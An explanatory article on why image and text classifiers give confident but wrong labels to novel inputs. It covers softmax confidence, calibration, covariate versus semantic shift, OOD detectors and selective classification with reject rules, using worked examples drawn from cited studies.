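# When a classifier's label and its confidence cannot be trusted on novel inputs

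## A classifier's label, its confidence and novel inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one class from a list its developers fixed before training. An image classifier in a photo library might choose among a thousand kinds of object, and one in a hospital among a dozen diagnoses. Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption. In practice, this assumption often fails. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Without some way to reject them, the program labels each selfie as a dish.

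Along with the label, a classifier usually returns a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the label is right. The confidence can stay high even when the input, such as a selfie, is unlike anything in the training data. A system that withholds doubtful labels therefore can't rely on the confidence alone.

### From an image to a label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a neural classifier as two functions in sequence. A feature extractor turns the image into features, the vector of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. A classification layer then turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

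pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose a network has three classes, and a photograph produces the logits 1.0 for airplane, 4.0 for cat and 0.5 for truck. The exponentials are 2.72, 54.60 and 1.65, which sum to 58.97. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.046 for airplane, 0.926 for cat and 0.028 for truck. The predicted label is "cat", the class with the highest probability. The confidence is that probability, 0.926, which the literature calls the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

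The probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". With three classes, the confidence cannot fall below one third, whatever the image. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the three logits above gives −9, −6 and −9.5, and the confidence in "cat" is still 0.926. An image whose logits are all low can therefore receive the same confidence as one with high logits.

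### A dog among airplanes, cats and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network reached an accuracy of 0.95 on test images from those three classes. The researchers then gave it images of dogs, for which every label it could return was wrong. The features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two apart. A detector that measured how far each image's features lay from those of the training classes scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

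An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The dog and a cartoon of a cat are both OOD, but they need different treatment.

The cartoon is a case of covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) formally defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), remains constant. The picture looks different but still shows a cat, so a correct label exists and a good classifier may find it. Blur, noise and a new camera also cause covariate shift. The dog is a case of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to no known class, so no correct label is available.

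*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes an image's semantic attributes, which determine its category, from its covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the category. A cartoon dog differs from the training images in both, but the semantic difference alone means that none of the classifier's labels is correct.

Researchers further divide semantic shift into near and far OOD, though no formula sets the boundary between them. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data in some way, as dogs resemble cats, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all.

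| Input to the airplane, cat and truck classifier | Kind of shift | Does a correct label exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat, like those in training | None | Yes, "cat" |
| Cartoon or blurred photograph of a cat | Covariate | Yes, "cat" |
| Photograph of a dog | Semantic, near OOD | No |
| Cartoon of a dog | Semantic and covariate | No |
| Handwritten digit | Semantic and covariate, far OOD | No |

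The distinction matters in practice because a detector can respond to the wrong kind of shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports experiments in which the leading methods of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, although their designers meant them to detect new classes. This works on far OOD inputs, which tend to look different as well. Performance fell significantly when the test combined near OOD inputs with altered images of known classes. In the running example, such a detector would flag the cartoon cat and accept the dog.

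Semantic shift is easy to confuse with label shift and with outliers. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. If a camera is moved to an airport, where nine in ten pictures show airplanes, the label distribution changes a great deal, but every picture still has a correct label. Some writers use "label shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "label shift" for changes in class frequency and reserves "semantic shift" for classes absent from training, which is the more useful convention here. An outlier, such as a hairless cat, may be rare in the training distribution but still belong to it, so its presence does not prove that the distribution has changed.

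### Calibration and ranking

A confidence of 0.926 invites the reading that the label has a 92.6% chance of being right. Calibration is the property that would make this reading true. In the definition that Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t from 0 to 1,

Pr(the label is correct | the confidence is t) = t

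If a classifier is well calibrated, 70% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. The usual check is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct labels, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

If a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every label and is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, it is perfectly calibrated on those photographs and its ECE is zero. But its confidence can't help identify the 100 errors, because they have the same confidence as the 900 correct labels.

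Calibration measures other than ECE have the same problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average does not worsen any known calibration measure, even though it removes everything the probabilities conveyed about individual cases. The paper traces the point that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that a classifier that is always wrong can have an arbitrarily small loss on the confidence problem taken alone. This happens if it assigns very low confidence to its wrong labels, which softmax permits when there are many classes.

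Conversely, a network's confidence can be very badly calibrated and still separate correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.52 to each of its 900 correct labels and 0.51 to each of its 100 wrong ones. Good calibration would require about half the labels at each confidence to be right, but a threshold of 0.515 separates the correct labels from the wrong ones without error.

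Withholding labels requires this second ability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states it as a ranking condition, under which a label that is more likely to be correct than the label for another input must receive higher confidence. The condition constrains only the order of the confidence scores. If it holds, some order-preserving function will convert the scores into true probabilities, so calibration can be done afterwards. No function can do this for the constant 0.9, because it would convert every score to the same value.

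Repairing calibration after training therefore helps rejection less than one might expect. The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. In the textbook's figures, it reduces the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. But Rabanser and Papernot point out that a function that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same inputs at the top of the list, so a system that accepts the top 80% accepts the same inputs as before.

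Temperature scaling can change the order of confidences when there are three or more classes. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.787, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give a lower one, 0.769. With T = 2, the first confidence becomes 0.576 and the second 0.644, so the order flips. The effect seems to be small in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks trained on CIFAR-100. It improved ECE each time but brought the networks hardly any closer to ranking every right label above every wrong one. On this evidence, calibration mostly improves the probabilities, though some of the literature still recommends it for improving rejection.

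Calibration also depends on the inputs. If we add 200 photographs of dogs to the 1,000 photographs above, the network with the constant confidence of 0.9 is right on 900 of 1,200 inputs, or 75%. It is no longer calibrated, although the network itself has not changed.

### Selective classifiers

Classifiers with a reject option go back at least to Chow in 1957. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, define the modern version as a pair (f, g). The classifier f predicts a label, and the accept rule g returns 1 to output that label or 0 to output "don't know". Most designs build g from a reliability score s(x) and a threshold τ, with g(x) = 1 whenever s(x) ≥ τ. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence.

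Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives a label:

φ(g) = E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate among the labels it gives:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(g)

E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On a labelled test set, coverage and selective risk can both be computed by counting. Suppose the airplane, cat and truck classifier labels 1,000 test photographs and gets 50 wrong. A threshold rejects 100 of the labels, of which 40 are wrong and 60 are correct. Coverage is then 900/1,000, or 0.9, and selective risk is 10/900, or about 1.1%, compared with 5% without the threshold.

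Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the score ranks well it lowers risk too. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with an ordinary network and its maximum softmax probability as the score:

| Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.79% |
| 0.90 | 2.89% |
| 0.80 | 1.05% |
| 0.70 | 0.42% |

So the plain confidence is a good guide to errors on images from the training distribution. The network with a constant confidence of 0.9 has no such curve, because any threshold accepts every image or none. But every image in the test belonged to one of the ten classes, so the test didn't cover the dogs-among-cats problem.

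Novel inputs have no correct label, so someone has to decide what counts as an error on them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts every accepted OOD input as an error. Selective risk is then the number of accepted mistakes on known classes plus the number of accepted OOD inputs, divided by the number of all accepted inputs. If 200 dogs are added to the test set above and 150 of them pass the threshold, the risk rises from 1.1% to (10 + 150)/1,050, or 15.2%, even though the system's outputs for airplanes, cats and trucks have not changed.

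Their coverage also has a different denominator: it is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system accepts. That share is still 0.9 here, while coverage over all inputs is 1,050/1,200, or 0.875. Anyone comparing published figures should check which definition of coverage applies. The counting rule suits semantic shift, but it would count a correct answer as a failure if the system labeled a cartoon cat "cat".

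Li, Sha and colleagues split the decision to accept into two questions, each with its own score and threshold. The first is whether the input is in-distribution, meaning of a kind the classifier was built for. If it is, the second is whether the predicted label can be trusted. A dog fails on both counts. A murky photograph of a cat that the network labels "truck" is the right kind of input, but its label is wrong. The cartoon cat may be an unfamiliar kind of input that still gets the correct label. The people who run a classifier partly decide what it was built for, so Yang and colleagues define OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

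Most researchers have worked separately on detecting novel inputs (OOD detection) and predicting when a label is wrong (failure prediction). A user who receives a wrong label has no reason to care which of these tasks the system failed at.

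## Why the label and the confidence can both be wrong

### A probability with a condition attached

The airplane, cat and truck classifier must choose one of its three classes even when the picture shows a dog. Its softmax score for "cat" is therefore a conditional probability, an estimate of how likely the picture is to show a cat given that it shows an airplane, a cat or a truck.

The chance that a label k is correct for an input x has two factors:

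P(y = k | x) = P(known class | x) × P(y = k | x, known class)

The chance that a label is right is the chance that the input belongs to a known class, multiplied by the chance that the label is right if it does. Softmax estimates only the second factor. Suppose the chance that a picture shows something new is 0.9, so the first factor is 0.1. If the network gives "cat" a confidence of 0.97, and that figure is accurate given that the picture shows a known class, the chance that the label is right is 0.1 × 0.97, or 0.097. If the confidence is too high, the chance is lower still. The network can't learn the first factor from its training data, because every training image belongs to a known class.

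The label and the confidence fail together because both come from the same logits. Labeling the dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.97 may even be sensible given the network's training, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. Ordinary training rewards good estimates of the conditional probability of each class. Giving each class a probability of one third would be a useful warning but a poor estimate of that probability.

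### Confident labels for noise

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how confident ordinary classifiers are on inputs that have no correct label. One of their networks had an error rate of 1.69% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91% on images of random Gaussian noise, 92% on characters from printed typefaces, and 87% on black-and-white photographs of animals and vehicles.

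They attribute much of this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, a logit that leads each of the other nine by 3 gets a probability of 0.69, and a lead of 5 gives 0.94. A nearly even split requires all ten logits to be nearly equal, which seldom happens by chance.

In the same experiments, confidence was badly wrong as a probability but still ranked inputs quite well. It tended to be lower on novel inputs than on familiar ones, even where it was high on both. Hendrycks and Gimpel summarized this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen novel one. The AUROC was 0.90 for the digits against Gaussian noise and 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 network against photographs of scenes, although the average confidence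 on the scenes was 72%.

The ranking got worse when the novel inputs were closer to the training data. A text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects reached only 0.75 against posts on five subjects left out of its training. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts, and its average confidence on the blog posts was 93%. The left-out newsgroup posts had no correct label among the 15 subjects, but the words in a blog post do have correct tags, so some of the tagger's confidence may have been justified.

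### Scaling an input without limit

The exponential turns a modest lead in one logit into high confidence, but it doesn't explain why any logit leads on an input far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in a large class of networks, the lead eventually grows without limit as the input moves farther away.

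Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU activations. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of this kind is piecewise affine: it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant,

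zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + bₖ

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor a moves it along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is a(vₖ · x) + bₖ. As a grows, the constants bₖ become negligible and the class with the largest vₖ · x leads by a growing margin, so its softmax probability tends to one.

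With two classes the arithmetic is short. If the gap between the logits is 0.5a, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5a)):

| Scaling factor a | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The input at a = 20 is further out in the same direction than the input at a = 1, but it is no better an example of its class.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no region gives two classes the same vector vₖ. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly violate it unless its output were constant. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the effect. With a temperature of 10, the two-class network above still reaches a confidence of 0.99995, but at a = 200 instead of a = 20.

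An older design behaves in the opposite way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training points:

zₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each bump fades with distance from its training point xₗ, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated a distance beyond which this holds. In an example with three classes and γ = 1, suppose the absolute differences between any two classes' weights add up to at most 10. Every probability is then within 0.01 of one third once the input is about 2.4 units from the nearest training point.

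An RBF network can use the same softmax and training loss as a ReLU network, yet its confidence is guaranteed to be low far from the training data. The ReLU network's high confidence there therefore comes from how it computes its logits, not from softmax. Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

They also measured how confident ordinarily trained networks were on unrelated image collections. In the table, SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and the noise is random or shuffled pixels that have been blurred and rescaled.

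| Training set | Confidence on its own test images | Confidence on unrelated image sets | Confidence on noise | Even split over the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 0.01 |

The networks' average confidence falls on unrelated images but stays far above an even split across the classes. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on house numbers.

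The 0.821 for MNIST comes from handwritten letters, and a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero, so part of that confidence is justified. The 0.492 is an average over grayscale photographs that look nothing like digits, and confidence on individual photographs was as high as 99.6%. The MNIST network's 0.463 on noise is about half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel had found with a different network and a different kind of noise, so no single figure describes how confident a digit classifier is on noise.

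### Inputs that stay within range

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, and they measured how much they had to scale images of uniform noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

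They then projected the scaled noise back into the valid range by resetting any pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore trigger the effect, but these images are unusual. At a scaling factor of 8.1, about seven in eight noise values end up at the maximum, so the picture is almost entirely white.

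The network's design also affects how high its confidence can go. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that confidence can tend to one only if the logit gap tends to infinity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, prevents this by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalization, which rescales using statistics from the training data, may not prevent it, because inputs far from those data can still produce very large logits. Even bounded logits give little protection if the bound is loose, since a gap of 10 is enough for a confidence of 0.99995.

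In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found evidence of the opposite tendency for inputs of ordinary size. A network's predictions often drifted towards a constant as its inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, or 0.1 each for ten equally common classes.

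They ran experiments on eight image and text datasets. For each shifted test set, they trained a simple model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs, and used that model's success as a measure of the shift. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the constant, which tended to shrink as the shift grew.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. The features of training images lie mostly along a few directions that the next layer's weights respond to. The features of shifted images lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The final output therefore depends mainly on the network's biases, which are constants that stay the same for every input. When the researchers computed the output from these constants alone, it came close to the class frequencies.

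This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The theorem applies to inputs scaled up until their size outweighs any loss along the way, whereas Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only inputs of limited size. The confidences in the table above fit a small drift towards 0.1. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 0.949 on its own test images to between 0.738 and 0.800 on unrelated image sets.

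The drift has exceptions, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur. Digits deliberately altered to fool an MNIST classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled "impulse" noise added to photographs of faces had the same effect on a network trained to estimate age. Its age estimates rose with the noise, so the researchers suspect that it used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can produce a strong response because it contains something the network learned to use.

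All these experiments used covariate shift, so they give little direct evidence about what happens when a classifier without a dog class is shown a dog. A drop in confidence also has no effect until someone acts on it. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a right label, a penalty of 4 for a wrong one and no penalty for abstaining. The standard classifier never abstained, however large the shift.

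### Features the network never learned

Dogs resemble cats, so there is little reason to expect their features to weaken as they pass through the network. Li, Lu and colleagues use inputs of this kind to argue against most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the network clearly favors one known class over the others. They argue that neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and that no adjustment to the formula will change that.

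The detector that scored only 0.537 at picking out dogs from airplanes, cats and trucks used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class center, adjusting for how widely the features spread in each direction. A better distance would not have helped much. If a dog and a cat have identical features, they also have identical logits, confidence and any other score calculated from those features.

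Such a demonstration is easy with only three classes of tiny photographs, so Li, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. For novel inputs they used ImageNet-OOD, which contains object classes outside the thousand, along with photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

The researchers trained an "oracle" for each combination, a linear classifier that learned to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of the novel images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the novel inputs in advance. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. A classifier with a curved boundary might do better, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they call the remaining error irreducible for any method that works from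 the features. Like the oracle, though, that classifier would need novel examples to train on.

This error fell slowly as networks got larger. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, it was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

The oracle also showed that ordinary detectors made poor use of the features even where these contained enough information to reveal novelty, because only a few of the many directions in feature space mattered and the rest added noise. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this by tuning the Mahalanobis detector on the novel images, which would not be available in advance in practice. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components (the directions along which the pooled features varied most) and kept the number of components that gave the best result. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.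 For the vision transformers, this accounted for nearly all of the gap between the ordinary detector and the oracle.

The selection did not transfer to other kinds of novel input. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures, plants and animals significantly worse. Which components are useful depends on the novel inputs, and the designer of a detector doesn't know those in advance.

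Pre-training can supply missing features, sometimes by accident. In a comparison of 54 models, Li, Lu and colleagues found a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for models whose pre-training included ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Accuracy on the thousand ImageNet classes hardly changed. This supports the argument about features, since these models had already learned to recognize the supposedly new classes. For the same reason, their scores probably overstate how well they would detect classes that appeared nowhere in their training.

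### Hesitation between known classes

Missing features also affect scores based on logits. Using these scores to detect novel inputs has a further problem, because it confuses uncertainty about which known class applies with uncertainty about whether any does. A classifier can be unsure which of two known classes an input belongs to when it clearly belongs to one of them, and it can confidently assign a known class to an input that belongs to none.

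A photograph of a cat sitting on a truck belongs to the training distribution, but two labels fit it, so the network's probability may be split between them. ImageNet contains many such pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the networks' uncertainty was much higher on ImageNet images that human annotators had given several labels than on other ImageNet images. Uncertainty alone separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

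Whether rejecting the image of the cat on the truck is a mistake depends on the system's purpose. If the system is meant to detect new classes, the rejection is a false alarm. If it is meant to withhold doubtful labels, the rejection may be right when users expect the one label that an annotator chose, but it has no benefit when they would accept either "cat" or "truck".

A network can also assign high confidence to its label on an input from no known class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks, then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence had almost the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold would reject the dogs and keep the trucks. This is stranger than the example of dogs among cats, because dogs and trucks look nothing alike. The features the network had learned for separating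 the two kinds of vehicle happened to put dogs on the truck side.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was about as confident on photographs of striped textures as on familiar images, and every logit-based score tested was close to chance at telling the two apart.

Li, Lu and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, then counted how many novel images also passed. Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, an average of 66.5% passed. On ImageNet-OOD, the share ranged from 83% for a ResNet-18 to 56% for the largest vision transformer. With other logit-based scores, the average was also over 60%.

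The reported figure was even higher for text. The model, BART, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set in the same way, about 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, were accepted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels, so its pairs have correct answers and a system might be right to accept them. The figure is evidence against using BART's confidence to detect unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted labels were wrong.

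### Evidence from other data

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the features may contain no sign of novelty, and that a detector may miss the sign even when it is there. Work published in 2026 suggests that the relative importance of these two failures varies a great deal from one problem to another.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, responds to them directly and describes its findings as complementary. It began with a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing, when tested on picking out memos as novel. The test was flawed because memos had been among the training classes, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Once Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

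So not every reported failure on near OOD inputs counts against the detector. But the flaw can't explain the dogs among cats, because Li, Lu and colleagues left dogs out of training. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairings of familiar and novel image sets and found the pattern that signals such a flaw in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The preprint attributes the pattern there to the difficulty of the task.

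Even with the corrected test, detectors missed some of the information about novelty in the network's internal signals. Over 19 settings, a linear classifier that had access to the novel examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. Ordinary detectors, which lacked that access, did worse by varying amounts. For the four document classes that Balachandran held out in turn, the best ordinary detector scored between 0.86 and 0.94, so "not detectable" is an overstatement. The phrase is nearly accurate for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, because every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with access to the posts scored 0.88.

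In those experiments the information was mostly present. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, reports a case where it seems largely missing. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to novel examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Classifiers trained with such examples averaged only 0.54, and did noticeably better in only a minority of settings. These models predict numerical quantities instead of classes, so the result does not apply directly to image classifiers. But it shows that the oracle's poor results in Li, Lu and colleagues' tests are not unique to photographs, and that a better score would have had little information to use.

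Two classifiers can be equally accurate on known classes but differ in how well they expose an unknown one, so a developer has to test for that separately. Li, Lu and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between accuracy and detection among weaker ImageNet models, but a much looser one above about 75% accuracy. To isolate the effect of training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images to compare 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Accuracy was an unreliable guide to detection among these networks.

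## Deciding which predictions to reject

Developers of a system that withholds labels must first decide which labels it should withhold. The literature offers two targets: wrong labels, whatever their cause, and all inputs from outside the training distribution, regardless of label. Under either target, the system should reject the dog that the classifier labels "cat", but the targets differ on other inputs.

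### Wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, sort inputs into five cases. The table applies them to the airplane, cat and truck classifier.

| Case | Example | To reject wrong labels | To reject OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | Photograph of a cat, labeled "cat" | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar and wrong | Murky photograph of a cat, labeled "truck" | Reject | Accept |
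| Shifted and right | Cartoon of a cat, labeled "cat" | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted and wrong | Cartoon of a cat, labeled "truck" | Reject | Reject |
| New class | Photograph of a dog, with any label | Reject | Reject |

Much of the research on OOD detection tests only on familiar images and new classes, leaving out the two shifted cases. Researchers who do include shifted images disagree about whether to accept them all or reject them all.

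Averly and Chao point out that each policy suits only a hypothetical classifier. Accepting all familiar images and all shifted ones would be right if the classifier never made a mistake on either. Accepting all familiar images and rejecting all shifted ones would be right if it were always correct on familiar images and always wrong on shifted ones. They propose instead to reject the inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong. Under this rule, it may be right to accept a sketch of a cat if the classifier is robust and to reject the same sketch if the classifier is weaker.

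Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for the same target, partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the photographs become OOD, whereas anyone with the true labels can check whether a prediction is right. But the true labels can be vague too, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether their brightest picture of a dog still counts as a dog.

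Their other reason is that even a perfect OOD detector would let some wrong labels through. They simulated one using the known origin of every test image. In 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the wrong labels, and all the ones it missed were on familiar images. With covariate shift, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct labels.

The share of wrong labels that a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel, and the classifier mislabels all of them and 5% of the other 900. The detector then catches 100 of the 145 wrong labels, or 69%.

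The choice of target can change which detector looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors under both targets, the results of pairwise comparisons depended on the target. The target also affects how to build a detector. Most detectors learn what is normal from the whole training set, including images the classifier gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed those images before fitting a simple detector, the average share of errors it caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

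The case for rejecting OOD inputs is that a network can be expected to do well only on data like its training data. A developer who has measured accuracy only on photographs has no evidence that the network's labels for cartoons are reliable, even when they are correct. The set of OOD inputs also stays the same when the developer retrains the network, while the set of mislabeled inputs changes. Sometimes the shift itself matters. A hospital would want to know that a scanner had started producing odd images, even if the diagnoses were still correct.

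Wrong labels are a better target than novel inputs for a system meant to withhold doubtful labels, because wrong labels are what harm the user. Novelty is still evidence that a label may be wrong, and the weight it should get depends on how much harm errors and rejections cause.

### Chow's rule for familiar inputs

Suppose first that every input belongs to a known class. A wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct label costs nothing. Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier's label for input x is wrong. Accepting the label then costs r(x) on average, and rejecting it costs c. The cheaper choice is to

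accept when r(x) ≤ c

This is Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, five rejections are as bad as one wrong label, so the system should give a label only if that label has at least a 0.8 chance of being right. The classifier should also choose the most probable class, since any other choice would raise r(x).

If the softmax probabilities are accurate, r(x) is one minus the confidence, and Chow's rule becomes a threshold on confidence. The rule has an effect only if the rejection cost c is fairly low. A three-class network's confidence is always at least one third, so it would never reject anything if c were above two thirds.

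The same ranking works for a developer who has a limit on rejections instead of a cost. If human reviewers can handle 10% of the inputs, the developer gets the lowest error rate by sending them the 10% with the highest r(x).

### A rule for mixed traffic

A deployed classifier usually receives both familiar and novel inputs. Selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD) is the problem of rejecting the novel inputs along with the familiar ones the classifier is likely to get wrong. The best rule again follows from comparing the expected losses from accepting and rejecting an input.

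Let q be the share of novel inputs in the traffic, and m the cost of accepting one. Let pᵢₙ(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, which measures how common inputs like x are among familiar ones, and let pₒᵤₜ(x) be the corresponding density for novel inputs. The chance of error r(x) now applies only if the input is familiar. Accepting inputs like x costs

(1 − q) · pᵢₙ(x) · r(x) + q · pₒᵤₜ(x) · m

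The first term is the cost of wrong labels on familiar inputs, and the second is the cost of giving any label to novel ones. Suppose that rejecting a familiar input costs c and rejecting a novel one costs nothing, because it had no correct label to lose. Rejecting inputs like x then costs

(1 − q) · pᵢₙ(x) · c

Accepting is the better choice if the first amount is no larger than the second. Dividing both by (1 − q) · pᵢₙ(x) gives the rule:

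accept when r(x) + b · g(x) ≤ c

Here g(x) = pₒᵤₜ(x) / pᵢₙ(x) is the ratio of novel to familiar density, and b = q · m / (1 − q). If g(x) is 5, inputs like x are five times as common among novel inputs as among familiar ones. The system should always reject predictions where familiar inputs never occur.

Suppose that 10% of the traffic is novel, accepting a novel input has a loss of 1, and c is 0.2. Then b = 0.1 × 1 / 0.9, or 0.111. The table shows the rule applied to three inputs.

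| r(x) | g(x) | r(x) + b · g(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.072 | Accept |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.576 | Reject |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.311 | Reject |

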